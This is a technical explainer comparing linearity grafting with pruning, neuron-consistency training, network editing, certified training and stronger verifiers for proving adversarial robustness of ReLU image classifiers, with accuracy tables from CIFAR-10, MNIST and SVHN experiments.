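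Transformers have non-linear steps that are not activation functions. Their self-attention layers multiply quantities that both depend on the input, and no line az + b in one variable can replace such a product. Grafting could still linearise the ordinary activations between the attention layers, but the verifier would have to relax the remaining non-linear steps. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) describes transformer verification as being at a very early stage. On one vision-transformer benchmark, Zhou and colleagues raised the share of verified properties only from 59% to 61%.

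In control tasks, a proof has to cover a large range of physical states instead of a small region around one image. This is like a very large ε, and a single line would have to replace the activation over the whole range. Zhou and colleagues proved the stability of a controller for a model quadrotor over such a region in 29 hours, while the verifier without their improvements did not finish in three days. For tasks like this, verifiers usually split the range of inputs instead of individual neurons. Grafting would therefore not directly reduce the number of splits, and could help only by tightening the bounds in each part. Retraining would also have to change, because it trains the network to classify attacked images and a controller does not predict classes.

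## How does grafting compare with other ways of making verification tractable?

Grafting makes a network easier to verify by replacing some of its ReLUs with linear functions. Other methods keep the ReLUs and train or edit the network so that fewer of them are unstable. Certified training fits the network to computed bounds. Another approach is to improve the verifier's search for a proof without changing the network.

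Both grafting papers include certified training in their experiments. For the other approaches, most of the evidence comes from separate experiments with different networks, test images and time limits.

### Pruning weights

*Can Pruning Improve Certified Robustness of Neural Networks?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) tests whether removing weights makes robustness easier to prove. Setting a weight to zero narrows the interval that interval arithmetic gives for the next neuron's pre-activation, sometimes enough to keep the interval on one side of zero.

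They also designed a penalty on unstable neurons called NRSLoss. It adapts the ReLU stability loss to networks with batch normalisation, which rescales the values in each channel and multiplies them by a learned factor g. The penalty is

−tanh(1 + l·u/g²).

Li and colleagues take a small g to mean that a channel matters little, so they want the penalty to be highest for unstable neurons in such channels. The 2022 grafting rule has a similar aim. For a neuron with l = −1 and u = 1, the penalty is 0.995 if g = 0.5 and −0.64 if g = 2, as intended. But training depends on the gradient of the penalty, and tanh is nearly flat near its maximum. The gradient with respect to l is 0.04 in size when g = 0.5 and 0.15 when g = 2, so here the penalty acts more strongly on the neuron in the more important channel.

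Their CIFAR-10 network had seven layers, like ConvBig, and they used the same fast adversarial training as the grafting experiments. After training for 200 epochs, they removed a fifth of the weights, reset the rest to their initial values and trained again. After 16 rounds, about 3% of the weights remained. The table compares their results with the 2022 results for grafting ConvBig. Both used ε = 2/255 and 300 seconds per image.

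| Network | SA | RA | VA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-layer network, no pruning | 82.4% | 68.6% | 1.5% |
| Smallest weights pruned | 62.2% | 55.4% | 23.5% |
| Smallest weights pruned, with NRSLoss | 60.7% | 51.0% | 25.0% |
| Whole channels pruned | 56.9% | 49.6% | 26.0% |
| ConvBig, no grafting | 84.90% | 68.10% | 1.30% |
| ConvBig, 30% grafted | 71.97% | 54.97% | 27.30% |
| ConvBig, 50% grafted | 62.23% | 47.73% | 39.12% |

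The paper's abstract highlights a gain of 24.5 points under adversarial training. This came from network slimming, an existing method that removes whole channels with a small g. NRSLoss added only 1.5 points to ordinary weight pruning, which is equal to three of the 200 test images.

Grafting 30% of ConvBig's neurons gave about the same robust accuracy as pruning its smallest weights, but standard accuracy was ten points higher and verified accuracy about four points higher. Grafting 50% gave the same standard accuracy as pruning and almost 16 points higher verified accuracy, but robust accuracy was nearly eight points lower.

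A verified accuracy measured on 200 images can easily be off by six points, so only the larger of these leads is convincing. Li and colleagues also verified the networks from every round and reported the one with the highest verified accuracy on the test images. Because that choice favours pruning, it strengthens the case for grafting here.

On SVHN, pruning preserved standard accuracy better than grafting did in 2022. The Hydra pruning method raised verified accuracy from 2.0% to 41.5% and lowered standard accuracy from 94.8% to 91.2%. Grafting reached a verified accuracy of 57.80% in 2022 but lost 11 points of standard accuracy. The full 2025 method reached 68.00% verified accuracy with almost no loss of standard accuracy, though its standard accuracy of 88.34% is still below the pruned network's.

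The 16 rounds of pruning take about 3,200 epochs of retraining in total, compared with 100 for grafting. However, removing whole channels makes the network smaller. For adversarially trained networks, removing roughly another 30% of the channels cut verification time by 60% to 80% and reduced the memory the verifier needed.

### Training neurons to behave consistently

*Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) trains networks so that their neurons tend to stay on the same side of zero when the image changes slightly. For each training image x, an attack searches for a permitted perturbed copy x′ on which the neurons behave most differently than on x. The loss then penalises this inconsistency. Unlike the ReLU stability loss, this method needs no pre-activation bounds.

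Because the sign of a neuron's pre-activation provides no useful gradient, Liu and colleagues instead use the cosine of the angle between a layer's pre-activation vectors for x and x′. The cosine only loosely tracks whether neurons switch on or off. If the pre-activations of two neurons change from (3, 0.1) to (3, −0.1), the second neuron switches off but the cosine is still 0.998. If they change from (3, 0.1) to (1, 2), neither neuron switches, yet the cosine is 0.48. The loss may therefore do little to stabilize neurons whose pre-activations are close to zero, which are among the easiest to make unstable.

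The method still worked much better than its competitors in some tests. Liu and colleagues trained MNIST networks for perturbations of up to 0.3 and verified them at three radii, using 1,000 images and up to 120 seconds per image. The table gives the share of images verified on the largest network, with the share of stable neurons in brackets. This network appears to have the same design as ConvBig. TRADES and PGD training are forms of adversarial training.

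| ε in verification | TRADES | PGD training | ReLU stability loss | Neuron consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94.5% (78.4%) | 87.8% (69.3%) | 86.0% (48.4%) | 96.6% (92.1%) |
| 0.2 | 2.3% (17.2%) | 0.2% (10.0%) | 1.5% (4.3%) | 46.3% (68.7%) |
| 0.3 | 0.0% (0.1%) | 0.0% (0.0%) | 0.0% (0.0%) | 0.0% (52.5%) |

At ε = 0.2, consistency training allowed the verifier to complete proofs for nearly half of the images, and standard accuracy was 99.0%, within 0.3 points of the other methods. At ε = 0.3, the verifier completed no proofs, even though more than half of the neurons were stable. Stable neurons make verification easier, but the remaining unstable ones can still make a proof impractical.

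The first row is the most relevant to grafting, because Chen and colleagues also used ε = 0.1 on MNIST. Grafting half of their ConvBig network raised its verified accuracy from 0.10% to 82.30%. In the table, PGD training alone gave 87.8%, possibly because Liu and colleagues trained for perturbations three times as large as the ones they verified. Someone with an MNIST network that is hard to verify could try training for larger perturbations before altering any activations.

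Consistency training also produces an ordinary ReLU network, which any ReLU verifier can process. Liu and colleagues contrast this with grafting, which changes the architecture.

*Training for Verification* (2024), by Xu, Mozumder and colleagues, adapts existing stability methods and develops several new ones. Liu and colleagues describe one of these, bias shaping, which changes an unstable neuron's constant during training. For example, if a neuron has limits of −0.5 and 1.5, adding 0.5 to its constant moves the limits to 0 and 2, which makes the neuron stable. According to the abstract of *Training for Verification*, the methods can increase stability substantially without compromising accuracy, and verifiers then perform several times better. If that holds on the networks used for grafting, these methods would offer a better trade-off than grafting does on CIFAR-10.

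### Editing a finished network

Baninajjar, Rezine and Aminifar (2024), in *VNN*, make a trained network sparser by solving a linear program for each layer in turn. The program minimizes the sum of the new weights' absolute values. On every image in a validation set, the new weights must preserve the predicted class, keep each ReLU active or inactive as before, and change the layer's outputs by no more than a chosen tolerance.

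Even with a tolerance of zero, the program can change a neuron's weights substantially. A first-layer neuron in an MNIST network has 784 weights and a constant, while 200 validation images impose only 200 conditions on its output. The program can therefore set most of the weights to zero and still reproduce the neuron's behaviour on those images.

This makes verification easier because the width of a first-layer neuron's interval is proportional to the sum of the absolute values of its weights. The program reduces this sum but keeps the pre-activation for the unperturbed image the same wherever the neuron is active. The interval therefore narrows around the same centre and is less likely to contain zero.

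The constraints cover only the unperturbed validation images, so a verifier still has to prove that the edited network is robust, even though the paper's title mentions "hard robustness guarantees". On an MNIST network with five hidden layers of 100 neurons, the incomplete verifier ERAN proved robustness to perturbations of up to 0.02 for 13.5% of test images before editing and 74.5% afterwards.

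Baninajjar and colleagues also ran a complete verifier, Marabou, on their smallest network, which had two hidden layers of 50 neurons. They tested 200 images against nine rival classes each, which makes 1,800 cases:

| Result | Original network | Edited network |
|---|---|---|
| Proved robust | 41 | 1,237 |
| Proved not robust | 805 | 275 |
| Undecided | 954 | 288 |

The original network would be robust in only 995 cases even if all its undecided cases were robust. The edited network is robust in at least 1,237, so editing made the network more robust as well as easier to verify. The CIFAR-10 results do not support the same conclusion about grafting.

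However, the test is small, and this network had apparently not been adversarially trained, so it had a lot of robustness to gain. On larger networks, Marabou timed out in over 75% of cases. The image experiments used only MNIST, and Liu and colleagues doubt that the method would scale to large networks. On networks it can handle, the method is quick, taking between 40 seconds and about ten minutes per network on a laptop.

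### Adding these methods to grafting

Developers can combine grafting with stability training and sparsity, because these act on the ReLUs and weights that remain after grafting. When Chen and colleagues added the ReLU stability loss, an ℓ1 penalty and small-weight pruning to grafting on CNN-B, verified accuracy rose from 50.40% to 52.55%.

Robust accuracy rose by about as much, from 58.76% to 61.08%. The gap between the two was 8.4 points before the change and 8.5 afterwards. These techniques therefore seem to have made the grafted network resist attacks on more images, which gave the verifier more candidates to prove, but they did not help it prove a noticeably larger share of them. This would also explain why the unstable neuron ratio did not fall.

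Neuron consistency might add more. When Liu and colleagues combined it with the ReLU stability loss on their largest MNIST network, the share of images verified at ε = 0.2 rose from 1.5% to 88.5%, and standard accuracy fell by half a point. On their smallest network, adding it to PGD training lowered the share verified by ten points and standard accuracy by 3.9 points. No published experiment appears to combine neuron consistency with grafting.

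### Certified training

Chen and colleagues wanted provable robustness without certified training. They argued that training on IBP bounds makes a network adapt to a very weak verifier and restricts what it can learn. Grafting leaves the proof to a much stronger verifier, so the network can keep more flexibility.

The 2022 linearity grafting paper compared grafting with other methods on CNN-B with CIFAR-10, and Han and Kim made a similar comparison in 2025 with newer certified training methods. All results are for ε = 2/255, and training times are in minutes.

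| Year | Training | SA | RA | VA | UNR | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Adversarial training only | 79.95% | 62.23% | 37.40% | 15.85% | 23 |
| 2022 | Certified training | 58.00% | 48.62% | 47.55% | 0.96% | 976 |
| 2022 | Grafting, 50% | 74.08% | 58.76% | 50.40% | 5.36% | 68 |
| 2025 | IBP | 61.47% | 51.78% | 49.50% | 1.45% | 77 |
| 2025 | MTL-IBP | 71.52% | 62.01% | 57.00% | 7.43% | 183 |
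| 2025 | CTBench | 70.99% | 61.06% | 58.30% | 5.71% | 184 |
| 2025 | Grafting, 2025 rule | 73.16% | 57.17% | 51.60% | 5.08% | 39 |

In 2022, the grafted network did better than the certified network on every measure except the number of unstable neurons. Its standard accuracy was 16 points higher, its verified accuracy was 2.85 points higher, and it trained in a fourteenth of the time. It may also have actually been more robust, since its verified accuracy was higher than the certified network's robust accuracy. However, that margin is only 1.8 points, and the two figures come from different sets of images.

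However, a stronger baseline was available. The IBP method in the 2025 comparison dates from 2021, and Chen and colleagues cite the paper that introduced it. In Han and Kim's run, it beat the 2022 baseline on both standard and verified accuracy and took 77 minutes instead of 16 hours. Compared with this method, the 2022 version of grafting would have had much higher standard accuracy, but only about one point more verified accuracy and little time saved. Lyu and colleagues also reported verified accuracies of about 54% with CROWN-IBP in 2021, though on a different network.

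Newer certified training methods achieve higher verified accuracy than grafting. MTL-IBP, which De Palma and colleagues proposed in 2023, trains on a weighted mix of a loss from attacked images and a loss from IBP bounds. The attack loss helps preserve accuracy, and the bound loss keeps the network easy to analyse. Han and Kim used CTBench, a library and benchmark for certified training, but do not specify which of its methods they ran.

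These methods benefit from the division of labour that Chen and colleagues recommended. MTL-IBP leaves five times as many unstable neurons as plain IBP and relies on a complete verifier to handle them. The MTL-IBP network has more unstable neurons than the grafted one, yet its verified accuracy is 5.4 points higher.

Grafting with the slope loss gave a standard accuracy of 71.09%, the closest match to the CTBench network's 70.99%. Its verified accuracy was 52.00%, 6.3 points below CTBench's, and its robust accuracy was 56.44%, 4.6 points below. At nearly equal standard accuracy, certified training therefore produced a network that resisted attacks better and was proven robust on more images. That network was also faster to verify, at about 7 seconds per image compared with 14 for the grafted one.

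Grafting still has an advantage in training time, but how large it is remains uncertain. The table gives Han and Kim's figure of 39 minutes for grafting, about a fifth of the time for CTBench, but they do not say whether this includes the initial adversarial training. In the 2022 total of 68 minutes, the initial training took 23 minutes and the rest took about 44. Han and Kim's figure is close to 44 minutes, which suggests that it covers only the stage after grafting. If so, adding 23 minutes would bring the total to about an hour, or a third of the time for CTBench.

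Han and Kim expect the gap in training time to widen for larger networks, but they compared the methods only on the small CNN-B. The gap in hours will probably grow because every method takes longer on a large network. The ratio of training times may not grow, though, because IBP adds a similar proportion of extra computation to each layer whatever the network's size. A comparison on ConvBig or ConvHuge would be more informative, because those are the networks where grafting helps most.

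Certified training also seems to have the advantage at larger perturbations. At ε = 8/255, Li and colleagues combined it with pruning and NRSLoss and reached 31.5% verified accuracy and 39.0% standard accuracy. The best grafted CNN-B reached 21.40% verified and 49.81% standard accuracy. Its robust accuracy was 29.62%, so even a perfect verifier could not have raised its verified accuracy much above that figure. The networks and test images differ, but at this ε certified training seems to give higher verified accuracy and grafting higher standard accuracy.

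Pruning can improve certified training without the usual loss of accuracy. At ε = 2/255, pruning raised verified accuracy from 43.0% to 51.2% and standard accuracy from 54.1% to 62.2%, averaged over five training runs. The abstract mistakenly attributes this gain to standard training. But the unpruned network was a weak baseline, and pruning only brought it to about the level IBP reached on CNN-B.

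Some research on certified training also addresses neuron stability. *Improve Certified Training with Signal-to-Noise Ratio Loss to Decrease Neuron Variance* (Wei et al., 2024) adds a loss that controls the variance and stability of neurons, aiming to restrict the network less. The paper reports better results than existing methods on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

Grafting could also be applied to a certified network, which Han and Kim leave to future work. Easier verification alone could add at most about 5.0 points of verified accuracy for MTL-IBP and 2.8 for CTBench, the gaps between their robust and verified accuracy. Grafting is probably most useful on a network that has already been trained adversarially, where starting again with certified training would take longer.

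### Stronger verifiers

Grafting lowers accuracy permanently to make up for a weakness in today's verifiers, so its value depends on how long that weakness lasts.

In the 2025 experiments on CNN-B, the verifier proved robustness for 36.70% of images before grafting and 51.60% afterwards. A stronger verifier would cancel this gain if it could prove about 15 percentage points more on the original network. If it proved more than 57.17%, the grafted network could not match that result with any verifier, because its robust accuracy of 57.17% is the most that could be verified. The original network's robust accuracy is 63.00%, which leaves room for a verifier to exceed 57.17% on it.

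Recent results suggest that grafting may no longer be worthwhile for networks as small as CNN-B. BICCOS verified 54.5% on CNN-B-Adv, which seems to have the same architecture, and this is higher than the verified accuracy of CNN-B after grafting with either rule. However, the two results come from different training and different images, and the sample is small.

The case for grafting is stronger on larger networks. In the 2025 experiments, α,β-CROWN without grafting proved robustness for at most 1.50% of CIFAR-10 images on ConvBig, ResNet-4B and ConvHuge. Han and Kim cite only components of α,β-CROWN from 2021 and earlier, so they may not have used its latest features. But a verifier would have to improve a great deal to match the 46.20% achieved with grafting on ConvBig.

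Several recent verifiers use the fact that neurons can become stable during the search. In the toy network f(x) = 0.6 + 2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 0.5), both neurons are unstable for x between −1 and 1. If the search splits the first neuron and considers the half with x ≥ 0, the second neuron's input runs from 0.5 to 1.5, so that neuron is now stable and needs no split. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* introduces VeriStable, which records the neurons that the search has fixed as active or inactive and looks for others that have become stable as a result. The paper reports preliminary results in which VeriStable outperformed α,β-CROWN on some benchmarks. The Clip-and-Verify method of Zhou and colleagues similarly updates neurons' limits as the search narrows the region.

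With such methods, the length of the search depends less on the initial number of unstable neurons. They help most once the search has made some splits, so they may not help much if the first bounds are so loose that the verifier gives up early, as it did on the original ResNet-4B. Grafting could work well with these methods because it tightens the bounds before the search begins.

Mixed-integer verifiers can also treat only some of the unstable neurons as separate choices. For those neurons, they require the variable d, which selects the ReLU's active or inactive piece, to be a whole number. They use the triangle for the others, and the lower bound on f remains valid.

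The toy network needs only one whole-number variable. Its first neuron has a positive weight, so minimising f pushes that neuron's output down to the bottom of the triangle, which is the ReLU itself, and relaxing the neuron does not loosen the bound. Requiring d to be a whole number for the second neuron only gives a minimum of exactly 0.1, which proves the property, while requiring it for the first neuron only leaves the bound at −0.15.

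The same is true of any neuron in the last hidden layer that has a positive weight in f. But f is the score of the correct class minus that of a rival, so the sign of the weight depends on the image. A neuron with a weight of 2 to "cat" and −1 to "dog" has a weight of 3 in f when the image shows a cat and −3 when it shows a dog. A verifier can treat the neuron differently for each image, whereas a graft replaces its activation for all of them.
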